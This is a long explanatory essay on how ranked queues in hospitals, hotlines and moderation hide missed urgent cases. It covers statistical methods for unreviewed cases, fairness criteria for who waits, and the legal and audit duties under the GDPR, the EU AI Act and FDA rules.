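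Contraction requires cases to be assigned to reviewers at random, and it provides no information about the 40 cases that Ana left unopened. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) gives the idea a more rigorous statistical basis by treating the assignment of reviewers as an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects who gets a review but is unrelated to the urgency of the case. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's comparison of shifts relies on similar reasoning.

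A strictly ranked queue can make these methods useless. If every reviewer works down the same list and stops at about the same place, their choices no longer differ, and no one opens the cases at the bottom.

### Filling in missing outcomes

An organisation can also treat agreement among its staff as evidence. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose recording a case as negative if experts almost never choose to review cases like it, on the assumption that such consistent judgements are correct. They tested this on calls to Allegheny County's child-protection hotline from before it had a screening tool, taking "almost never" to mean a predicted chance of investigation below 5%. The method made little difference to measured accuracy, probably because screeners dismissed few kinds of report that consistently.

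Most records show only one person's decision on each case. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) therefore infer agreement among experts by checking whether a model's prediction of the decision depends on many experts' past choices or only a few. They warn that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a bias, and that the data alone can't show whether this has happened. In the example of typical and atypical cases, if staff reviewed 4% of atypical cases instead of 5%, a 5% cutoff would mark all the unreviewed ones as not urgent and make the original error permanent.

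A pseudo-label is a model's estimate of a missing outcome. Lenders use a similar approach, called reject inference, to estimate whether applicants they turned down would have repaid (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*). Chang and Wiens's pseudo-labeling method first trains a model on tested patients and uses it to estimate each untested patient's chance of disease. It then retrains the model on the real results and the estimates together. The method lowers the estimates most for untested patients who resemble those doctors usually test, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

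Chang and Wiens tried this method on data from 5,301 hospital patients, hiding some sepsis results to imitate biased testing. Its median AUC was 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. In fully simulated data, a model that ignored untested people had a higher AUC (0.815 against 0.787), but its accuracy varied more across groups.

Pseudo-labeling relies on the recorded features containing everything relevant that doctors knew when they chose whom to test. The 2,738 implausible blockages show what can happen when the features leave something out. The method also provides no information about patients whom doctors never test. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that guessed labels can amplify biases caused by which data are available. In the earlier example, there is a 35% chance that none of the ten reviewed atypical cases is urgent. If none is,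 a model could estimate a risk near zero for the other 190, and retraining would reinforce that estimate.

Calculating the rate of urgent cases as if none of the unknown cases were urgent, and then as if all were, gives its lower and upper bounds without guessing the missing outcomes. Of the 200 atypical cases, one is known to be urgent, nine are known not to be, and 190 are unknown, so the true rate is between 0.5% and 95.5%. For typical cases, it is between 5% and 55%. The recorded rates are the lowest possible values, and the ranges overlap so much that the data can't show which group is at higher risk.

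Assuming that unreviewed cases are no riskier than reviewed ones would narrow the ranges to 0.5–10% and 5–10%. That seems reasonable if staff are good at spotting urgent cases, but if they overlook atypical ones, unreviewed cases could be riskier, which the assumption rules out. Wide ranges can still support some decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that it is sometimes possible to construct an algorithm that is more accurate for two groups, and no less fair by a chosen measure, whatever the missing outcomes are.

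### Reviewing low-ranked cases at random

All of these methods rely on data an organisation already has. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) points out that such data come from the decision system people want to improve. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* adds that purely observational data can't reveal label bias, and that finding it may take a planned experiment. For a ranked queue, the simplest experiment is to review a random sample of low-ranked cases.

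Suppose staff review 300 random low-ranked cases and find no urgent ones. If 1% of low-ranked cases were urgent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so staff can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are urgent. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no urgent cases, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. If one of the 300 is urgent, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

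A 1% limit may not be reassuring, because the radiology department leaves 25,550 scans unread in a year, and 1% of them would be about 255 urgent findings. The sample also has to include enough cases from each group that matters. If only 60 of the 300 cases are atypical and none of those 60 is urgent, the miss rate for atypical cases could still be as high as about 5%.

A much smaller sample can reveal a large error. In the example of typical and atypical cases, 30 randomly chosen atypical cases would include three urgent ones on average, whereas, judging by the records, only one atypical case in 200 is urgent.

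The department that reads flagged scans first may already have such a sample. If its radiologists use their remaining 13 readings each day for unflagged scans, strictly in order of arrival, and arrival time is unrelated to urgency, they read 300 of these scans in about 23 days. A department that ranks every scan by its exact score gets no such sample. If it set aside one of its 30 daily readings for a random low-ranked scan, it would need 300 days to read as many, and each day a higher-scoring scan would lose its place.

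The reviewers also have to recognise urgent cases. If they miss a fifth of those at the bottom of the list, then finding none in a sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 1.25% on the share of cases there that are urgent, rather than 1%. Reviewers may miss fewer if the priority scores are hidden from them.

Random review is harder to justify when the review can do harm. Catheterisation carries a risk of stroke, and an unexpected visit from child-protection staff can frighten a family. An organisation can instead follow a random sample through later records, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer did for all untested patients. This method misses people who go elsewhere for care, and the organisation learns of harm from a missed problem only after it has happened.

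### When treatment changes the outcome

Even reviewing every case wouldn't solve the problem if the review changes the outcome that the score predicts. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues give the example of a home visit that makes a child safer. If the family does well afterwards, the risk looks low in the data.

Suppose 40% of children in one group would come to harm without a visit, and visits reduce this to 10%. In another group, 20% would come to harm with or without a visit. If staff visit everyone, a model trained on the results will rank the second group as twice as risky as the first. Staff who follow the model would move visits from the first group, where they prevent harm, to the second, where they don't. Harm in the first group would then rise towards 40%, and the model would rank that group as riskier once it had enough new data.

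A hospital can avoid part of this problem by training its score on an outcome that treatment doesn't change. Reading a scan doesn't change whether it shows a bleed, but it may well change whether the patient dies. Training on findings therefore preserves evidence of danger that training on deaths would lose, but the score still doesn't measure how much earlier attention would help.

Treatment decisions can also make a pessimistic prediction come true. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient because they expect no recovery. The patient's death then looks like proof that the doctors were right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who were unconscious after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, it was impossible to know whether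 they would have recovered consciousness, because treatment was withdrawn or they had another fatal event, such as organ failure.

At least three experts estimated each of these patients' chances if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues compared a model trained only on known outcomes with one trained to agree closely with the experts. The two models ranked patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, the first model's predictions differed from the experts' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second model's by 5. Training for this agreement made the second model's probabilities much less accurate for patients whose outcomes were known. Its average squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for always guessing 50%.

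The first model learned from a group in which 68% recovered, so it probably overestimates the chance of recovery for patients whom doctors had judged hopeless. The experts may be closer to the truth. But doctors with similar training made many of the original decisions to withdraw treatment, so a model's agreement with the experts can't show how many of the 1,429 patients might have recovered.

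## Fairness criteria for who waits

Even with perfectly accurate scores, a hospital would have to decide whose waiting matters most, because moving one patient up the list moves others down. People may judge a queue's fairness by any of several criteria, and a queue can rarely meet them all.

### Order of arrival

Under first come, first served, staff take cases in the order they arrive. Lawmakers have long treated this as impartial. According to *Queues in Law*, the US Pacific Telegraph Act of 1860 required operators to send messages "in the order of their reception", with priority only for government dispatches.

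*First Come, First Served?* (John and Millum, 2020) argues that serving people in order of arrival works well when they have similar needs or when nobody knows how their needs differ. Staff can start immediately without comparing candidates, and nobody can use money or connections to move forward. It also keeps waits as equal as possible without wasting capacity. Suppose two patients a day start to need a kidney, and one kidney a day becomes available. The first six patients wait 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 days. If the third and fifth patients trade places, the waits become 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 and 3 days. The average is still 1.5 days, but the variance, which measures how spread out the waits are, rises from 0.9 to 1.6.

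Avi-Itzhak and Levy (2004) concluded in *On measuring fairness in queues* that the variance of waiting times can be used to compare the fairness of many queueing rules. But variance doesn't account for need. If all scans take equally long to read, a radiologist who reads a brain bleed before an earlier wrist X-ray increases the variance, which makes the queue less fair by this measure.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, object that order of arrival doesn't treat people equally because it favours well-off people, who hear about a treatment sooner, travel faster and can queue without worrying about work or childcare. John and Millum reply that wealthy people can exploit lotteries too, and that better access can make a queue fairer. The objection probably matters more for patients arriving at a hospital than for a list of scans,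 where the order depends partly on when the scanner was free.

### Whether time waited creates a claim

John and Millum argue that waiting creates no claim to priority by itself, though a patient who has waited four hours may feel entitled to go ahead of someone who has just arrived. In one of their examples, a government promises to announce by the end of the week how it will distribute a scarce flu drug, and frightened people start queuing on Monday. The government isn't obliged to serve those people first because they queued.

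Shoppers resent someone with two items who cuts in front of them, but not someone who uses the express checkout. John and Millum explain this difference with a duty of fair play, which requires people who benefit from a queue's rules to follow them. An organisation that sets up a queue also makes a commitment to the people in it. If a hospital has promised to count waiting time, for example through an ageing rule, it has a strong reason to do so.

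On this view, an emergency patient who overtakes others under a known triage rule doesn't wrong them. But a hospital that tells patients it will see them in turn, and then ranks them by a score, breaks its commitment. A patient who gets sicker while waiting has a stronger claim because their need is greater, and an up-to-date score should reflect that.

Haustein and Jox have proposed "last come, first served" for a mental health centre. Filleul and Racine (2025), in *Envisioning a Living Ethics Approach to the Allocation of Scarce Resources*, call the idea original and provocative but criticise its reliance on experts deducing rules from principles. The rule could help if a queue never clears and early treatment works much better than late treatment. In such a queue, treating people in order of arrival eventually means everyone is treated late, while treating the newest patients first gives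 some people early treatment and others none. That would be hard to justify to those who get none.

### Equal shares of service

Raz, Levy and Avi-Itzhak (2008), in *Class Treatment in Queueing Systems*, use a different measure of fairness between individuals. At every moment, each person present deserves an equal share of the service staff are providing. A person's advantage or disadvantage is the service they receive minus the shares they deserved while there.

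Suppose two shoppers reach a checkout almost together, and the one in front needs five minutes while the other needs one. During the first five minutes, each deserves half of the cashier's time, so the first shopper gets 2.5 minutes more than a fair share and the second gets 2.5 minutes less. If the second shopper goes first, the imbalance is half a minute each way. By this measure, cutting in would make the queue fairer, although most people would resent it.

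The advantages and disadvantages of all customers add up to zero, so nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Treating groups equally doesn't prevent large losses for individuals. If customers from groups A and B always arrive in pairs, and staff serve the customer from A first in half of the pairs, neither group is at a disadvantage on average, but one person in every pair still is. This measure of advantage and disadvantage, like variance, ignores urgency.

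### Equal treatment of groups

Three criteria compare how a queue treats groups of people:

- **Equal average wait:** each group waits equally long on average.
- **Equal wait at equal need:** people who are equally urgent wait equally long on average, whichever group they belong to.
- **Equal chance of falling below the capacity line:** an urgent case is equally likely to go unreviewed in each group.

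Fairness criteria can conflict. In the FDA example at a load of 0.8, flagged scans wait 1.8 minutes on average and unflagged ones 49.2. Suppose half of the scans come from group A and half from group B. In each group, 100 of every 1,000 patients are urgent and the software flags 194 of the 1,000. It flags 95 of the urgent patients in group A but only 80 in group B.

Both groups wait 40 minutes on average, which meets the first criterion. But urgent patients wait 4.2 minutes in group A and 11.3 in group B. *One Size Fits None* (2025) reports a similar gap in a real triage model, which recognised 45% of the most urgent patients overall but only 28% of those under 18.

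A hospital could easily overlook the gap. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) starts from the principle that differences in waiting should reflect only clinical need. It uses 413,893 emergency department cases to compare patients by race, gender, age, language and insurance within each ESI level. The same kind of comparison would find no problem in the example above, because flagged patients wait equally long in both groups, and so do unflagged patients. The inequality arises because the software flags a smaller share of the urgent patients in group B. To detect it, the hospital would need evidence of clinical need from outside the triage system, such as later diagnoses.

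### Lowering the threshold for one group

Suppose the hospital lowers group B's threshold until the software flags 95 of its 100 urgent patients, and this raises the number of false alarms in that group from 114 to 330 per 1,000 scans. With the same radiologist and load, these are the average waits in minutes:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged scans | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Unflagged scans | 49.2 | 56.5 |
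| Urgent patients, group A | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| Urgent patients, group B | 11.3 | 5.9 |
| Non-urgent patients, group A | 44.0 | 50.6 |
| Non-urgent patients, group B | 43.2 | 37.0 |
| All patients, group A | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| All patients, group B | 40.0 | 33.9 |

Urgent patients in the two groups now wait equally long, but the groups' overall averages are 12 minutes apart. Non-urgent patients in group A wait almost 7 minutes longer than before. Non-urgent patients in group B wait 6 minutes less on average, but only because 216 more of them get a flag they don't need. The 570 who don't get a flag wait 7 minutes longer, like everyone else without one.

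The change is probably worthwhile, since delay harms urgent patients most and their average wait across both groups falls from 7.8 minutes to 5.9. Patients in group A have the strongest objection, because 22% of flagged patients in group B are now urgent, compared with 49% in group A, so some patients in B may go ahead of patients in A who are more likely to be urgent.

The hospital could also equalize waits at equal need by making the software worse for group A. If it raised that group's threshold until the software flagged only 80 of the 100 urgent patients, urgent patients in both groups would wait 10 to 11 minutes. This would greatly delay urgent patients in A and save those in B about a minute at most, so equal waits are a poor target by themselves. A more accurate tool for group B would avoid most of the conflict.

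Better accuracy can't remove every conflict between the criteria. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) lists three related standards from machine learning. Demographic parity requires the software to flag the same share of each group, which in this model gives the groups equal average waits. Equalized odds requires equal sensitivity and specificity across groups, which gives equal waits to patients with equal need. Calibration requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. Chouldechova proved that when one group has a larger share of urgent patients than another, these standards are incompatible except in special cases.

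The main objection to equal average waits is that groups can differ in need. If 20% of one group and 10% of another are urgent, even perfect software would rightly give the first group a shorter average wait. The best argument for equal average waits is that a hospital can check them without knowing anyone's true need. A large difference may be the first sign that a score underestimates need in one group, as the cost-based score for care management did.

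To apply the capacity-line criterion, suppose radiologists can read 30 of 100 scans, starting with the flagged ones. Before the threshold changes, about 4% of urgent scans in group A and 17% in group B go unread. Afterwards, about 8% go unread in each group, because the software now flags slightly more scans than staff can read. Staff therefore read no unflagged scans, including those of urgent patients the software still misses.

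This criterion focuses on the patients who lose the most, whom we can overlook if we only measure the average wait. But it ignores how long the other patients wait, and a hospital can check it only by reviewing a random sample of the unread scans.

### The worst off and the greatest benefit

Giving priority to the worst off usually means first helping the person who would fare worst without attention. Persad and colleagues call this "sickest first". It appeals because people feel a duty to rescue someone in immediate danger, while healthier people may recover or get help later. But it ignores how much treatment would help and assumes that the shortage is temporary.

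That assumption is reasonable when everyone in the queue is eventually served. In a department that reads only 30 of its 100 daily scans, helping one patient now means that another may never get help, even after becoming just as sick. Persad and colleagues therefore reject sickest first for treatments that are always scarce. They prefer to define the worst off as those who have lived the fewest years. Applied strictly, that definition would put infants ahead of 20-year-olds, a result they also reject.

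A queue designed for the greatest total benefit puts cases in whatever order prevents the most harm, which under suitable conditions is the order of the cμ rule. The argument for this approach is that, other things being equal, it is better to save five people than one. The main objection is that the total doesn't depend on who receives the benefit, so an extra year for someone who has already had a long life counts as much as one for someone who would otherwise die young.

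Disabled people can lose out for a related reason. Health economists often measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). If a year with a disability counts for less than a full year, saving a disabled person's life counts for less too. But if it counts for a full year, curing the disability counts as no benefit. University at Buffalo's *How to Allocate Scarce Health Resources* describes a paper by John, Millum and Wasserman, who call this dilemma the QALY trap and propose moderate extra priority for people who are worse off. For example, a hospital might multiply the benefit to worse-off patients by 1.5 when it orders its queue. A worse-off patient with a benefit of 3 points would then go ahead of a better-off patient with a benefit of 4, but not one with a benefit of 10.

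In *Principles of justice in health care rationing*, Cookson and Dolan report that members of the public in small-group discussions seemed to support a mix of need, total benefit and equality. Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. Combining principles is sensible, but someone must then decide how much weight each one gets.

### Attention in proportion to merit

All these criteria are harder to apply when nobody knows who is most urgent. Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, propose that each case's chance of a high place should reflect its chance of deserving one. They use "merit" for whatever the ranking should reward, which can be need. A ranking is φ-fair if this holds for every case and every place k:

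P(the ranking puts the case in the top k) ≥ φ × P(the case truly belongs in the top k)

φ runs from 0, which imposes no requirement, to 1, which is fully fair. Suppose there is a 60% chance that scan A is more urgent than scan B. Sorting by score always puts A first. A fully fair ranking puts B first 40% of the time, and a ranking with φ = 0.5 does so at least 20% of the time. Software can produce a fully fair ranking by drawing a plausible value for each case's urgency from its estimated distribution, then sorting by those values.

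The best argument for this criterion is that someone with a 40% chance of being more urgent shouldn't always be ranked lower. The criterion may also give organisations a reason to improve their tools. When a tool is uncertain about one group, an organisation that sorts by expected merit can pass over that group and lose little by doing so. Under the fairness requirement, it loses more from that uncertainty and so has a reason to reduce it.

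The most serious problem for medicine is that the criterion takes into account who is more urgent, but not by how much. Suppose one patient is healthy except for a 5% chance of a bleed that does 20 points of harm an hour, and another certainly has a broken wrist that does 0.2 points an hour. The expected harm from delay is five times as high for the first patient, but a fully fair ranking would put that patient first only 5% of the time.

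Singh and colleagues consider a similar case, research projects with a small chance of great success, and reply that the definition of merit should change. A hospital could define merit as expected harm. But if it treats its estimates as correct, no uncertainty about merit remains. The fair ranking is then the ordinary order by score, and the criterion loses most of what made it distinctive.

Singh and colleagues found in experiments that fairness made recommendations of films and conference papers only slightly less useful to users. The stakes there are low, and the same items are ranked repeatedly, so the effects of chance average out. A patient who loses a single random draw in an emergency has no later draws to make up for it.

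### Lotteries among near-equal cases

*On the twin measure and system predictability and fairness* (2006) proposes that two identical customers who arrive together should leave at about the same time. A threshold can badly fail this test for patients who are almost identical. If two scans have nearly the same score but only one is above the threshold, their average waits differ by 47 minutes. A lottery doesn't remove that difference, but it gives both patients a chance of the shorter wait.

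In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend lotteries using the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. A person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason to give it to them. Broome argues that people with stronger claims should have a better chance, but that people with slightly weaker claims should still have some chance. This suggests a lottery in which each person's chance depends on the strength of their claim.

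Brad Hooker objects that such a lottery could be very unfair when claims differ greatly. In Jain and colleagues' version of this objection, a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win a kidney over one with a 99% chance, so they recommend a partial lottery. In the department that reads 30 scans, radiologists could read the top 15 as usual, then choose the other 15 by lot from places 16 to 45.

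Suppose each scan in places 16 to 30 has a 6% chance of being urgent, and each in places 31 to 45 has a 4% chance. In a lottery weighted by these probabilities, a scan in the first group has about a 57% chance of being read, and one in the second has about a 43% chance. Radiologists would miss about one more urgent scan a week than if they read the top 30. When Jain and colleagues tested a similar lottery on Swiss unemployment data, accuracy in choosing people who stayed unemployed for at least a year fell by 0.8%. A hospital might reasonably find even that small a loss unacceptable if it means more missed bleeds.

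Jain and colleagues reply that some of the loss may not be real, because the scores are uncertain too. This argument is good when the score can't distinguish the cases, but weak when a slightly higher score reliably means a slightly higher risk. In the first situation, order of arrival may work as well as a lottery. John and Millum argue that a lottery is fair because the organiser has no reason to expect any particular person to win, and because winning doesn't depend on a person's fixed characteristics. Order of arrival can meet both conditions, though differences in access often prevent it.

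### The same people last in every queue

Alphabetical order, in John and Millum's example, might seem fair if used once but is unfair when organisations use it repeatedly, because the same people always win. A priority score can also favour the same people each time if several queues use it.

Suppose an urgent patient must pass through three queues, and the software in each has a 20% chance of missing the urgency. The chance that all three miss it is 0.8% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they use the same score with the same inputs. In the shared case, staff may treat each low ranking as further evidence that the patient can wait, although all three come from one mistake.

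Jain and colleagues measure this problem by the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every decision-maker turns down. If three queues each reach 30 of the same 100 people, a shared score leaves 70 people with no attention, while independent orders would leave about 34. Sharing a score can still be right if the same 30 people need attention most in all three queues. Sharing is much harder to defend when the score is uncertain or the queues serve different needs.

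Early decisions can also affect later ones. A patient who never gets a scan has no finding in their record, which can lower their score in the next queue. Jain and colleagues use the term "patterned inequality" for situations in which people who receive one benefit become more likely to receive the next.

In one simulation, a partial lottery lowered the expected benefit by 2% but cut systemic exclusion by more than 20% when more than two decision-makers used it. Each queue needs its own draw, because a shared draw would again put the same people last in every queue.

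A lottery near the capacity line does little for someone whose score is far below it. Jain and colleagues suggest retraining a model several times on different samples of its data. People selected by every version get a place, and the others enter a lottery weighted by how many versions selected them. This can help people whose scores depend heavily on which records happened to be in the training data. But if all the versions lack the same important fact about a patient, they will all rank that patient too low. Using different information in different queues, or reviewing some low-ranked cases at random, would give such a patient a better chance.

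## Legal duties and audits for priority scores

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Whether it covers a place in a ranked queue depends on whether a score can count as a decision when a human acts on it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes a man who was refused credit because of his score and asked SCHUFA to explain its method and erase his data. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

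The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* treats as significant the referring German court's statement that a bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low. The Court also wanted to close a gap. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

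Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out that the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. But a triage score uses health data, and a hospital that made automated decisions with it would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

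### Applying the judgment to a queue

If a department ranks 100 scans by exact score and reads the top 30, every scan with a lower score goes unread that day, which fits the Court's description well. If radiologists instead read flagged scans first and then use their remaining capacity to read unflagged scans in order of arrival, 84% of unflagged scans go unread that day, which may or may not be "almost all". Allegheny County is outside the GDPR, but a European hotline with the same figures would be much further from the Court's standard, because the county's staff investigated only 66% of the families shown to them as high-risk.

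The judgment concerned credit, and there are several reasons why it may not extend to a queue:

- The effect must be serious. An extra nine minutes for a routine scan would hardly qualify, though a missed treatment window should.
- A place in a queue depends on other people's scores and on staffing. A scan that goes unread on Monday might be read on a quiet Sunday with the same score, so a hospital could argue that the shortage made the difference.
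- SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations. A hospital that runs its own software can explain both the score and its use, so the gap that worried the Court doesn't arise. The dispute would then be about whether staff had any real part in the decision.
- In content moderation, the score often describes a post, while the person who waits may be the user who reported it.

The staffing argument seems weak to me as a general defence, because a hospital that knows its capacity also knows roughly which scores will go unread.

 

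### Emergency calls and triage under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems by their purpose, so it can cover a queue even if it is unclear whether a score is a decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, published on EUR-Lex, include AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, AI that dispatches emergency services or sets their priority, and emergency patient triage systems. Copenhagen's cardiac arrest software would fall under the first. The list does not name child-protection hotlines or content moderation.

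A provider can avoid high-risk classification if its system poses no significant risk, including by not materially influencing decisions. A system can qualify for this exemption if it only performs a preparatory task, such as indexing files or translating documents. Sorting patients in emergency triage should not qualify, even though a nurse or doctor still assesses every patient who is seen, because the order influences who gets assessed in time. The exemption also never applies to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's health.

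The GDPR and the AI Act treat preparatory steps differently. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman read the SCHUFA judgment as bringing some of these steps within Article 22 of the GDPR, while the AI Act can exempt them. A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) were open for comment until July, with a final version planned for the end of the year. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the draft makes clear that a listed system remains high-risk even when humans are involved.

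Human oversight is a separate duty. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for over-reliance and override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign this work to people with the training and authority to do it. These powers are hard to use well in a ranked queue, because staff have little reason to overrule the score of a scan they haven't read.

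None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them:

| System | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including emergency triage and dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

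Some triage software is both a listed use and a medical device. It goes through the device assessment procedure, but on a plain reading the earlier date applies to it.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every copy of a model, including those sold later. If a company first sells a triage system in November 2027, a private hospital could buy an unchanged copy in 2029 without the new duties applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

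### FDA rules for triage software and alerts

The FDA regulates radiology triage software as a class II device, so manufacturers must meet special controls for that type of product. Federal regulations require them to test the software on enough patients from important subgroups and publish the results with their statistical uncertainty. Most new products enter the market through a 510(k), an application showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. The FDA cleared one such product, Harrison.ai's Annalise Enterprise, in March 2026, about three months after receiving the application.

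Harrison.ai had also petitioned the FDA to exempt this and three other types of radiology software from that review under certain conditions, arguing in part that radiologists readily notice changes in the software's safety or effectiveness. The FDA refused in April, Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. It replied that nobody may know a patient's true condition until after the software has contributed to a misdiagnosis. The petition's argument is even weaker for triage, because a radiologist who never reaches an unflagged scan has nothing to compare with the software's output. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) likewise warned that failures may be silent and appear only as delayed diagnoses or inappropriate triage.

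Software that doesn't analyse images or signals can avoid device regulation if it only supports a clinician's judgement. One condition in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, is that clinicians must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently. The FDA considers this condition unmet when a decision is time-critical, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review and people rely more on automated suggestions when they must act urgently.

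Under this guidance, software is a device if it alerts staff to sepsis, warns of deterioration from hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings, or recommends transferring a patient to a major stroke centre. The guidance is not binding, but the FDA's website still listed it as final in September 2026.

The FDA has not said where "time-critical" begins, as Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes. TriageGO makes its suggestion while a nurse is choosing a triage level, so it would probably count as time-critical. Software that sorts messages for a clinician to answer within three days is harder to classify, since a few of those messages may describe emergencies.

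Under the guidance, a prioritised list of treatment options is a form of decision support that can go unregulated. A clinician can check such a list for one patient, but couldn't check a ranking of 100 patients in the same way, even with more time to review each recommendation.

### What an overseer would need to see

Suppose the radiology department reads 30 scans a day after an average wait of four hours and closes the other 70 unread at midnight. An auditor who checks the 30 reports finds a signature on each. The average wait is also four hours, because the calculation leaves out every scan that nobody read. The auditor would need records of the whole queue to see the problem, and current rules require few of them:

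| Record or safeguard | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | FDA rule for radiology triage |
|---|---|---|
| Waits by score band and group | Not required, though providers must check their data for bias | Evidence of effective triage before sale, but no continuing record of waits |
| Longest waits | Not required | Not required |
| Cases closed unreviewed | Not required | Not required |
| Departures from the order | Staff must be able to override; no duty to count overrides | Not required |
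| Owner of threshold and capacity | Trained people must oversee the system, but need not control staffing | Not required |
| Way to contest a place | Explanations of some decisions; public services must plan for complaints | Not required |

The Act also requires organisations to monitor their high-risk systems and keep logs for at least six months. A regulator could reasonably expect those logs to include waiting times, but the Act doesn't explicitly require it. For now, most of the records in the table are only recommended. The American College of Radiology (ACR) suggests accreditation as a safeguard beyond the rules for devices, and an accreditor could ask for those records.

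Wait-time figures should include cases that are still open, and the department should count closures separately. Otherwise it could improve its figures by closing old cases sooner. The auditor would compare the waits in each score band with the FDA waiting model's predictions to see whether the queue is working as expected. The auditor also needs later diagnoses and a random review of low-ranked cases to find urgent patients whom the software ranked too low.

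These comparisons may require sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. Since July 2026, organisations that use AI have been allowed under the AI Act to process this data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The Act does not require them to look for bias.

The department should also log when staff depart from the order, although this is only weak evidence of how good the ranking is. If staff almost never depart from it, a patient could cite the log as evidence that the score is an automated decision under the SCHUFA judgment. An organisation that fears this has a reason not to keep the log, so a voluntary audit may omit it.

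One named person should be responsible for both the threshold for flagging scans and the capacity to read them. If one manager loosens the threshold while another cuts a shift, each change may look harmless, but together they can leave flagged scans unread. The person responsible should record how many cases they expect each change to push below the point in the queue where reading capacity runs out.

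### Contesting a place in the queue

When the GDPR permits an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a listed high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects someone. The 2026 amendments did not postpone this right, but the rules that classify triage systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether a patient could use the right before then.

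Neither right fits a queue well. A user whose report is still waiting may have no decision to contest, and a patient on a trolley can't wait a month for a reply to a complaint. A right to ask for a quick reassessment by someone who can change the priority would be more useful. That person should apply the same criteria as for everyone else, because each successful request makes other people wait longer and confident patients are more likely to ask.

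People also need to know they have been ranked. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system helps make decisions about them. A notice is of little use to an unconscious patient, or to a child whose teacher's report was screened out, so someone else has to be able to question the ranking on their behalf.
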